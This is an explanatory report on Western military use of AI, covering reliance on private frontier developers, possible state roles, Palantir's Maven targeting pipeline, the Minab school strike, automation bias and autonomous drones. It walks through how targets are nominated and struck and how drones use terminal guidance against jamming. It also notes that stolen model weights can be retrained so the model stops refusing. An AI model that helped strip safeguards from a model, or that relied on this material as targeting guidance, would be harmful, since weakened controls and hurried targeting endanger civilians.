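# Military uses of AI by Western governments, and whether the state should lead AI development

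## How Western governments came to depend on private AI companies

Western armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intercepted messages and satellite images, propose targets, plan operations and write software. Private companies, most of them American, build the most capable of these systems. In earlier strategic projects such as the atomic bomb, the spy satellite and the Moon landing, a government decided what it wanted, paid for it and told its contractors what to build. AI companies choose what to build themselves and pay for most of it with their own and their investors' money. Governments then buy the result, much as banks and law firms do.

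Politicians and executives now disagree about whether governments should continue to depend on private AI companies. Their proposals range from tougher purchasing contracts to nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or control of a private company.

### What a frontier model is and what it takes to make one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. ChatGPT and Claude, the chat assistants of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, run on such models. Companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. A model is a very long calculation containing a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, the model weights. Training means finding good values for these weights. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or piece of a word (a "token") with the real text, and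 adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. After enough of this training, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Further rounds reward correct solutions, helpful answers, and refusals of requests that the developer does not want the model to fulfil. A company's policy on weapons, for example, can therefore be partly built into the model as well as written into the contract that comes with it.

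Building a leading AI model takes data, skilled staff and compute (computing power, chiefly specialised chips and the electricity to run them). The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, describes leading models that trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. Those figures are probably out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose them for several of their largest models. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a state-owned laboratory would face the same bottleneck as a private one. Skilled people are scarce too. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

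All this spending produces a file of weights. Reported model sizes have stayed near one trillion weights for three years. At two bytes per weight, the file is about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable servers without paying to train it, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests. Security officials therefore worry far more about the theft of weights than about the theft of most software.

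Possession of the weights also determines who controls a model from day to day. A developer that keeps its weights private usually sells access through an API, which sends customers' requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The developer can then monitor how customers use the model, change the model, or cut off access. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, developers released 45 through an API, more than by any other method. Some developers published the weights openly, which permanently gives up that control. Armed forces want secret work to stay on closed networks, where a model is harder for its developer to monitor or withdraw. Even then, the customer does not own the weights and needs the company for the next version.

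### How the money moved

The US military paid for much of early computing. The Army commissioned ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, during the Second World War. From the 1960s, the Department of Defense's research agency funded AI laboratories at American universities and the network that grew into the internet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance*, the United States accounted for as much as 69% of the world's research and development spending in the period after the war, compared with about 31% in 2020.

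The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government office, tracks who pays for American R&D. These shares come from NCSES's *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding*:

| Year | Federal government | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 53.9% | 43.5% |
| 1964 | 66.8% | 30.8% |
| 1980 | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| 2000 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| 2023 | 18.3% | 75.5% |

The 1964 figure is a peak and partly reflects the space programme, so the decline looks steeper when measured from 1964 than from 1953. After inflation, federal R&D funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, but business funding grew much faster. As a share of national output, federal R&D funding fell from 1.86% in 1964 to 0.62% in 2023, while business funding rose from 0.86% to 2.56%.

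Businesses already carried out 68% of American R&D in 1964, and they carried out 78% in 2023, so these figures mostly don't reflect companies replacing government laboratories. The bigger change was in who paid the companies. More than half of all federal R&D money went to them in 1964 ($45 billion of $78 billion), but less than a fifth did in 2024 ($28 billion of $148 billion). In the mid-20th century, the state led technology largely by hiring private firms and setting their goals. It has since lost much of its role as their funder, and the influence that came with it.

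The US federal government remains the biggest funder of basic research, the work furthest from a product, but the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that its share fell from 58% in 2000 to 40% in 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts the federal share at under 11% in development, the stage at which organisations turn knowledge into working products. Training a frontier model looks much more like development than basic research, so a government that wanted to lead would have to return to the stage where it now funds the least. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, a third of what the federal government committed to research in all fields in 2024.

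Universities lost the lead in AI when training the best models became too expensive for them. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the present boom, in about six days on two gaming graphics cards, which a university could afford. Google hired the three the next year, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. From then on, larger training runs kept producing better models, and only companies with large revenues or rich investors could keep paying for them. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities on their own produced one. Epoch AI, the research group behind the underlying data, picks the models by hand, so the count is not complete, but a few doubtful cases would not explain so large a gap.

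Ownership of AI supercomputers has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of known systems, found that companies held less than 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true private share may be higher, since companies are less likely to publish details of their systems. A government without its own supercomputer can still work on AI by renting time on private machines, but it then depends on a supplier.

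For most Western governments the supplier is also foreign. American organisations produced 50 of the notable models of 2025 and Chinese organisations 30, while Britain, France and Canada produced one each. This has led to interest in sovereign AI, meaning models, compute or data that a state can use without depending on foreign suppliers. Sovereign AI does not require state ownership, though politicians often confuse the two. *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper Il Foglio, makes this point against Italy's Five Star Movement, which has called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from big technology companies. A private Italian or European company could in principle keep Italian data under Italian control just as well.

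### Seven roles for the state

Governments already take part in AI development in several ways, and each gives them a different amount of control. The question of whether the state should lead therefore has more than two possible answers.

The state's lightest role is that of customer. The best-known case is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which applies AI to surveillance images and other battlefield data. According to Il Foglio, the state supplied money and loose oversight, and left companies free to develop the system on infrastructure built by Palantir, a data-analysis firm. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic integrated Claude into this infrastructure in 2024. As a customer, the state gets only the terms it can negotiate, and Anthropic and the Pentagon later clashed over those terms.

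Governments can also test AI models. In 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes examined an Anthropic model before its release. Anthropic had agreed to the tests and kept the final decision on whether to release the model. Regulators do not need such consent. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The United States has not adopted comparable federal rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). By November his tone had softened, and he told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails" so long as they did not leave the country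 well behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

As a funder, the state pays for work it wants done. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised more than $280 billion for American chip manufacturing and research in critical technologies. The state becomes a shareholder when it takes part of a company in return for its money, as Canada did in 2026 when it agreed to put up to $1.6 billion into Cohere, a Toronto AI developer. The two roles can overlap. Britain's Sovereign AI fund joined a funding round of more than £500 million for the chip designer Fractile in November 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* presents the investment as both support for domestic industry and a way to secure a stake in future hardware.

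The clear examples of the two strongest roles, director and owner, come from outside AI. The US government directed the Apollo programme through NASA, which set the goal and the timetable and supervised the work, while companies such as Grumman built the spacecraft and stayed private. The government owns Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs under the Manhattan Project, although it pays a contractor to run it.

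| Role of the state | What the state decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether to buy, and which terms to accept | What to build, whom to sell to, what the model refuses |
| Tester | What to examine and whom to warn | Whether to release the model |
| Regulator | What every developer must do or avoid | What to build within the rules |
| Funder | Which work receives public money | How to do that work, and everything outside the grant |
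| Shareholder | How to vote its shares | Daily management, and strategy too if the stake is small |
| Director | Goals, timetable and priorities | Methods, and any business outside the programme |
| Owner | All of it, including who may hold the weights | Nothing, unless the state hires it as a contractor |

A person can sensibly agree with only some of the rows. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both want federal rules for the most powerful models, and Il Foglio notes that neither speaks of nationalisation. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, wants a close partnership between the state and the software industry, and suspects that Amodei and Altman have come to favour a government role mainly to shed legal liability. Karp is not neutral either, because Palantir sells to governments.

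Governments also do not move through the rows in order. The Trump administration buys AI on a large scale and took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Two days after the president promised never to stifle AI, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was open to stakes in those companies as well. He said no when asked directly about nationalising the leading developers, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*, which deserves some caution because its publisher says it was partly produced with AI tools. The administration is therefore willing to hold shares in companies but reluctant to regulate AI, and it apparently opposes taking full ownership of the leading developers.

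Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher doubt that the lighter roles can last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that governments will involve themselves more deeply as AI becomes important to military and economic strength, and say they have seen no credible account of how light regulation of private developers could remain stable. They also consider it too dangerous for the US to run a national project that races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and favour an internationally agreed halt. Their forecast of growing involvement does not depend on their view of the danger, and the shareholdings and the accord of 2026 are consistent with it so far. As far as is publicly known, none of these steps lets a Western government choose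 what a frontier developer trains next.

### Using AI and building it

Whether armed forces should use AI and who should build it are separate questions, though arguments about the state and AI often mix them up. Someone who opposes AI in targeting might still want a public laboratory to build models for hospitals and tax offices. A general who wants AI in every headquarters might think that private companies will always build it better. A government that nationalised a developer would still have to decide whether its models may help to choose targets.

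Judging military use of AI depends on how often the systems err, whether officers check what the software proposes, and what the laws of war require. Deciding who should build the models depends more on money, skilled staff, security against theft, and how much power a society is willing to give one institution.

Who builds AI affects who can limit its military use. A private developer can decline to sell for a purpose it objects to, or train its model to refuse. Its reasons may be good or bad, and voters did not choose it to make that decision. If the state builds the model itself, no private developer can refuse, and any limit on military use has to come from legislatures, courts, or officials and soldiers who will not carry out an order.

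## AI in intelligence, targeting and military planning

Much of the AI that Western armed forces use is decision-support software, which sorts information or proposes actions for a person who then decides. The largest known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon's Project Maven. American staff used it to prepare thousands of strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, and NATO has bought a version for its headquarters.

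Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower purpose of building software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because American drones recorded more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the current system. It draws on official demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

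### From a drone image to a strike

Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals, written intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. The system also processes about six million pages of text a day, according to Pentagon officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Analysts used to collect such material from separate systems, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimates that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

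A computer-vision model then searches the video. Developers train such a model on pictures that people have labelled, until it can label each object in a new picture and score how well the label fits. If the score for "launcher" passes a threshold, a yellow box appears around the object on the analyst's screen. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer real launchers but produces more false alarms.

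False alarms can outnumber real finds even when the model is good. In a hypothetical area with 100,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers, a model that spots 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles will flag 95 launchers and 999 harmless vehicles. Fewer than one in ten flagged vehicles will be launchers, so a great deal depends on the person who checks them.

An analyst confirms that the object is labeled correctly and nominates it as a target. A Palantir employee told the military technology news site DefenseScoop that the software then packages the data attached to the detection and sends it to the next stage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, publicly demonstrated this step in March 2026 with three mouse clicks.

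Maven next lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the launcher and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and a planner picks one. Analysts, lawyers and commanders may all review a target before launch, and drones or satellites show the result afterwards. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

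Human approval can mean studying the evidence for an hour or just pressing a button, depending on the customer. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told the defence publication Janes that a person stays involved, but that militaries can choose how much of their targeting the system automates, within the law. Another Palantir representative described a case in which the software sent a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

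| Stage | What the software does | What a person does | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines the data feeds | Keeps the underlying records up to date | A record is old, or the correction sits in another database |
| Detection | Labels objects in images | Checks the labels | The model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, or misses a real target |
| Nomination | Packages the data on the object | Proposes it as a target | A hurried analyst accepts the label |
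| Planning | Ranks the available weapons | Chooses one | The data omit civilians nearby |
| Approval | Passes the plan on for review | Lawyers and commanders accept or reject it | Reviewers assume that someone earlier checked the facts |
| Assessment | Shows images taken after the strike | Judges the effect | The images do not reveal who was inside |

Having several people review a target provides less protection if they all see the same information. Four reviewers who rely on the same outdated record will probably all make the same mistake.

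### What a language model adds

Computer vision finds objects in pictures, and a language model lets staff ask questions about the whole collection in ordinary English. Palantir connects models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language abilities up to the time of CSIS's analysis. Users can ask about uploaded documents and build assistants for particular jobs. Another tool searches the rules on which secrets the United States may share with which ally, which usually takes a long time.

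A model of this kind can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time that no single image would show, such as launchers leaving a depot every third night. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published measurement supports either figure.

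Language models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but checking a summary of forty intelligence reports means reading all forty, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Language models sometimes state false things fluently, so a mistaken summary may look just like a sound one.

The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not simply switch on another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

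### How far the Pentagon has spread these tools

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a senior official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Marine Corps had allowed only certain units to use Maven, on one secret network, but a licence that began on 1 October opened it to every command. Stanley has also described uses outside targeting, including supply chains, troop readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He said the Iran war had exposed how poorly the Pentagon could track its own munitions stocks.

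On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, giving it its own line in the Pentagon's budget and making it easier to fund and harder to drop. Part of Project Maven had gained this status in 2023, but the Maven Smart System had not. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said that the deadline seemed aggressive for something that had grown so fast. She also thought that Maven was spreading because people like it. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

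Funding for Maven has grown along with its number of users. Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system together, so Maven's share is unclear.

Accounts differ on who owns Maven. Terrill describes it as government-owned software that Palantir developed, but Stanley called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product" in his demonstration. Both may be partly right, since the government could own the data and some of the AI models while Palantir owns the platform that runs them. If Stanley's description is closer to the truth, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Palantir. The Pentagon has also become less open about who runs the programme.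 *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not say who directed it.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chat assistants. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon announced one million unique users in February 2026, and Stanley put the figure at 1.7 million in the summer. The latest count, reported in September, was more than two million users in one week, about two-thirds of the three million people for whom the Pentagon built the site (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users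 in one week*). These figures show rapid growth, but they do not all measure the same thing. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, treats the June figure as daily users, while the Pentagon's February figure included anyone who had ever logged in.

Much of the work on GenAI.mil is office work, such as writing memos, making presentations and drafting recommendations for medals, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some staff doubted that the site offered more than the commercial products behind it, and others worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information.

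In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI on the separate networks that classified work requires. It signed with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX and Reflection AI, and later added Oracle. Financial Express reports that the agreements cover two levels of classified network and permit "lawful operational use", and that officials gave little detail about what the AI would do there. The eight companies have different roles, though press reports often describe them all as suppliers of models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computing on which models run. Nvidia supplies open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify, and Reflection AI had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot. Michael had earlier complained that the Pentagon depended on a single AI company for classified work, and promised that this would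 not happen again.

The agreements don't remove the shortage of secure computing. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper that the department cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. He wants Congress to pay for a programme called AI Arsenal, under which the government would own data centres and contractors would run them. The Pentagon would still buy most of its models.

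In October 2026 Feinberg also ordered a trial of AI software that would help decide how secret a piece of information is, a judgement the Pentagon has always reserved for specially appointed officials. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought automation could reduce the habit of classifying too much, but worried that it could also release real secrets faster than anyone would notice.

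### What the allies have bought or are building

NATO bought Maven for its military headquarters in 2025. A NATO representative told Janes that the alliance approached no other supplier and finished the purchase in six months, one of the fastest in its history. The representative also said that nine member countries were already using Maven in operations. NATO did not announce a price. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley said that his command in Virginia would start using the software that spring, as part of an expansion across the alliance (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

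Britain is building a network of its own, the Digital Targeting Web. It would let a sensor on a ship or satellite pass a target to whichever aircraft, drone or cyber unit was best placed to attack it. The government announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on the network and have it working in 2027. The network could include American software. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence and Palantir announced a partnership that could be worth up to £750 million to the company over five years.

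France has relied more on French companies. Thales and Atos formed a joint company to build Artemis.IA, a platform that searches and combines the armed forces' intelligence data, and the French procurement agency ordered the full version in 2022. In 2024 France set up a military AI agency with a budget of about €300 million a year. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, the leading French AI developer, on computers in France. Germany started later, and in 2025 its armed forces were still developing Uranos KI, which would combine data from drones and other sensors to watch the area around the German brigade in Lithuania.

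These systems do much the same jobs as Maven, but they differ in who could switch them off. NATO headquarters depend on an American company for a system they may need in a war, while France has accepted the cost of developing its own to avoid that dependence. For a smaller ally, Maven is probably quicker to adopt, and it works with American forces from the first day.

### Iran and Venezuela

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Pentagon officials claim more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and Stanley told a conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These officials spoke on the record but were also promoting the system, and nobody outside the government has checked how much of the pace came from Maven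 rather than from the number of aircraft and missiles available. The counts also include any targets struck by mistake.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI helped his staff work through large amounts of information and that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

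Less is known about the use of AI in Venezuela. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the country's former president, in an operation in early 2026, and the press reported that they had used Claude through a Palantir system. CSIS could not identify the system. Claude's role is not public, so the case shows only that the military had a commercial language model available during a raid.

### The strike on the school at Minab

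On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Public evidence establishes part of what happened. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base by 2017, and that play markings and a football pitch were visible in 2018.

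The account of how the school became a target rests mainly on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Bloomberg interviewed them, and the Los Angeles Times carried its report as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). According to these officials, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

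The officials blamed several things. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to check targets. Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and nobody can be sure one would have caught the mistake.

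Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, and said that users of tools like Maven often come to expect things the contract does not promise. If so, the staff relied on Maven for a check that neither the government nor Palantir had arranged.

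Many newspapers repeated these findings, but most relied on the same Bloomberg interviews and so are not independent confirmation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. It is also unclear whether computer vision or a language model assessed the site at all. The known error was an old entry in a human-made database, and such entries caused wrongful strikes long before AI. Maven is accused of moving the entry through the process faster and giving people a reason to check it less.

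The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body behind the mission and said that Iran alone had committed war crimes in the conflict. Officials said the Pentagon's own report was nearly complete, but in October Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering measures to force its release.

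### Speed, accuracy and over-trust

The best-known result on speed comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting team of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, made the more modest claim that staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to an Economist report cited by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The two comparisons differ about tenfold, perhaps because one covers a single targeting team and the other the planning of a whole operation. Either would be a large reduction in staff, but an exercise has no real enemy trying to hide or deceive.

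Published results on accuracy are much harder to find. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures cover only speed, staff numbers and volume. A fair test would compare how often Maven's users and a traditional team picked wrong targets and missed real ones. The Pentagon may hold such results in secret. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals for its wider effort to link sensors and weapons, or tracked progress towards them.

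Psychologists call the tendency to over-trust machine advice automation bias. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people who had a mostly reliable automatic aid were more likely than people without one to miss problems that the aid failed to report. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when their own instruments contradicted it. More recently, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI, while those with the least experience tended to distrust it. Most of the participants were not soldiers, so the results cannot show how often officers over-rely on AI. But they suggest that a short training course could raise trust in the software faster than it raises understanding.

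An order to check everything is hard for staff to follow when the software is usually right. An analyst who has confirmed 500 correct labels has little reason to expect the next to be wrong, and during a large attack each check delays the work. Armed forces could measure the problem by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch. They could then test whether more errors are caught when approval is slower or when a reviewer works from separate sources.

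After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff at Central Command had wrongly believed that Maven already made this kind of check. The new functions may well prevent another mistake like the one at the school, but they also give staff a better reason to leave the checking to Maven.

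## Autonomous weapons and cyber operations

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas Maven's users approve each target before an attack. Navies have used a narrow kind of autonomous weapon for decades, in guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The Pentagon now wants very large numbers of attack drones, and its planners think they may have to let some drones choose their own targets.

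### One drone, three degrees of autonomy

Both sides in Ukraine use small drones that explode on impact. In the simplest version, a pilot flies the drone from several kilometres away, watching video that its camera sends back by radio. The pilot finds a target, decides to attack it and steers the drone until it hits.

When a drone carries a small computer and image-recognition software, the pilot only has to bring it within sight of a target, such as a particular tank, and mark the target on the screen. The software then tracks the tank across video frames and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Engineers call this terminal guidance. The software may lose the tank in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle beside it, but it does not search for another target.

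With more software, a crew could send the same drone to a stretch of road and instruct it to attack any tank there. At take-off, nobody knows which tank the drone will hit, or whether any tank will be there. The software searches, scores what the camera picks up and attacks when a score passes a threshold. In a supervised version, a person watches and has a few seconds to cancel the attack.

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's main rule on these weapons, classes the drone with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the individual target. An operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon. The two drones may be physically identical, and a software update could turn one into the other,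 so inspectors would struggle to verify a treaty by looking at the hardware.

Autonomous drones do not require a frontier model. They run small vision models on cheap chips, and start-ups can build them. A frontier developer that refuses to work on autonomous weapons can keep its own model from being used to plan or coordinate drone attacks, but it cannot stop others from building the drones.

### What jamming has to do with it

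A jammer drowns out a drone pilot's commands with radio noise, and it has an advantage near the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer is 100 metres from the drone and the pilot's transmitter is 5 kilometres away, then at equal power the noise reaches the drone 2,500 times as strong as the commands. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends, so pilots lose many drones in the last few hundred metres.

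Terminal guidance uses AI to steer a drone through the last stretch of its flight, where jamming can cut its link to the operator. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that it raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. She relied largely on interviews rather than a controlled trial, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The Ukrainian and Russian armies also avoid jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them.

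Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person began, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target, except at long range. In a war over Taiwan, for example, drones might fly over the sea for hours without contact with their operators while the ships they were hunting moved.

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Pilots flew most of those drones, though people often cite such figures in favour of autonomous weapons. Ukraine planned to buy about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, by Bondar's account, compared with more than a million ordinary ones. The AI-guided share has grown since, and in 2025 the Pentagon paid Auterion to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance computers. The war has shown that cheap drones in huge numbers can do much of the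 work of artillery, but there is much less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because nobody has published a reliable count of such attacks.

### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats by August 2025, mainly to deter China. It spent about $1 billion over two years and missed that goal. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some systems were unfinished when the Pentagon selected them, and that in exercises the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. The Switchblade 600, an attack drone that the Pentagon bought widely, cost about $100,000 apiece and performed poorly against jamming. A Pentagon analysis found that many systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed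 GPS and communications, one of the main problems autonomy was supposed to solve.

A new unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over the work in 2025. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would raise the group's funding from about $226 million to about $54.6 billion. Nearly all of that depends on a special budget bill, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December 2026 that this route no longer seemed viable. Drone Dominance, a separate programme worth about $1.1 billion, is buying hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, most of them controlled by human pilots.

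In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Pentagon's scattered drone offices under one manager. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, the highest rank in the peacetime US military. His reason was that the technology changes faster than the Pentagon can buy it, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan quotes the same complaint about procurement from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces. Ryan thinks the command could help by bringing manufacturers closer to the units that use their drones. The officials preparing the command promise that the Pentagon will decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's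 *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained their timetable, dated 30 November:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment |
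| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a nominee to lead the command |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

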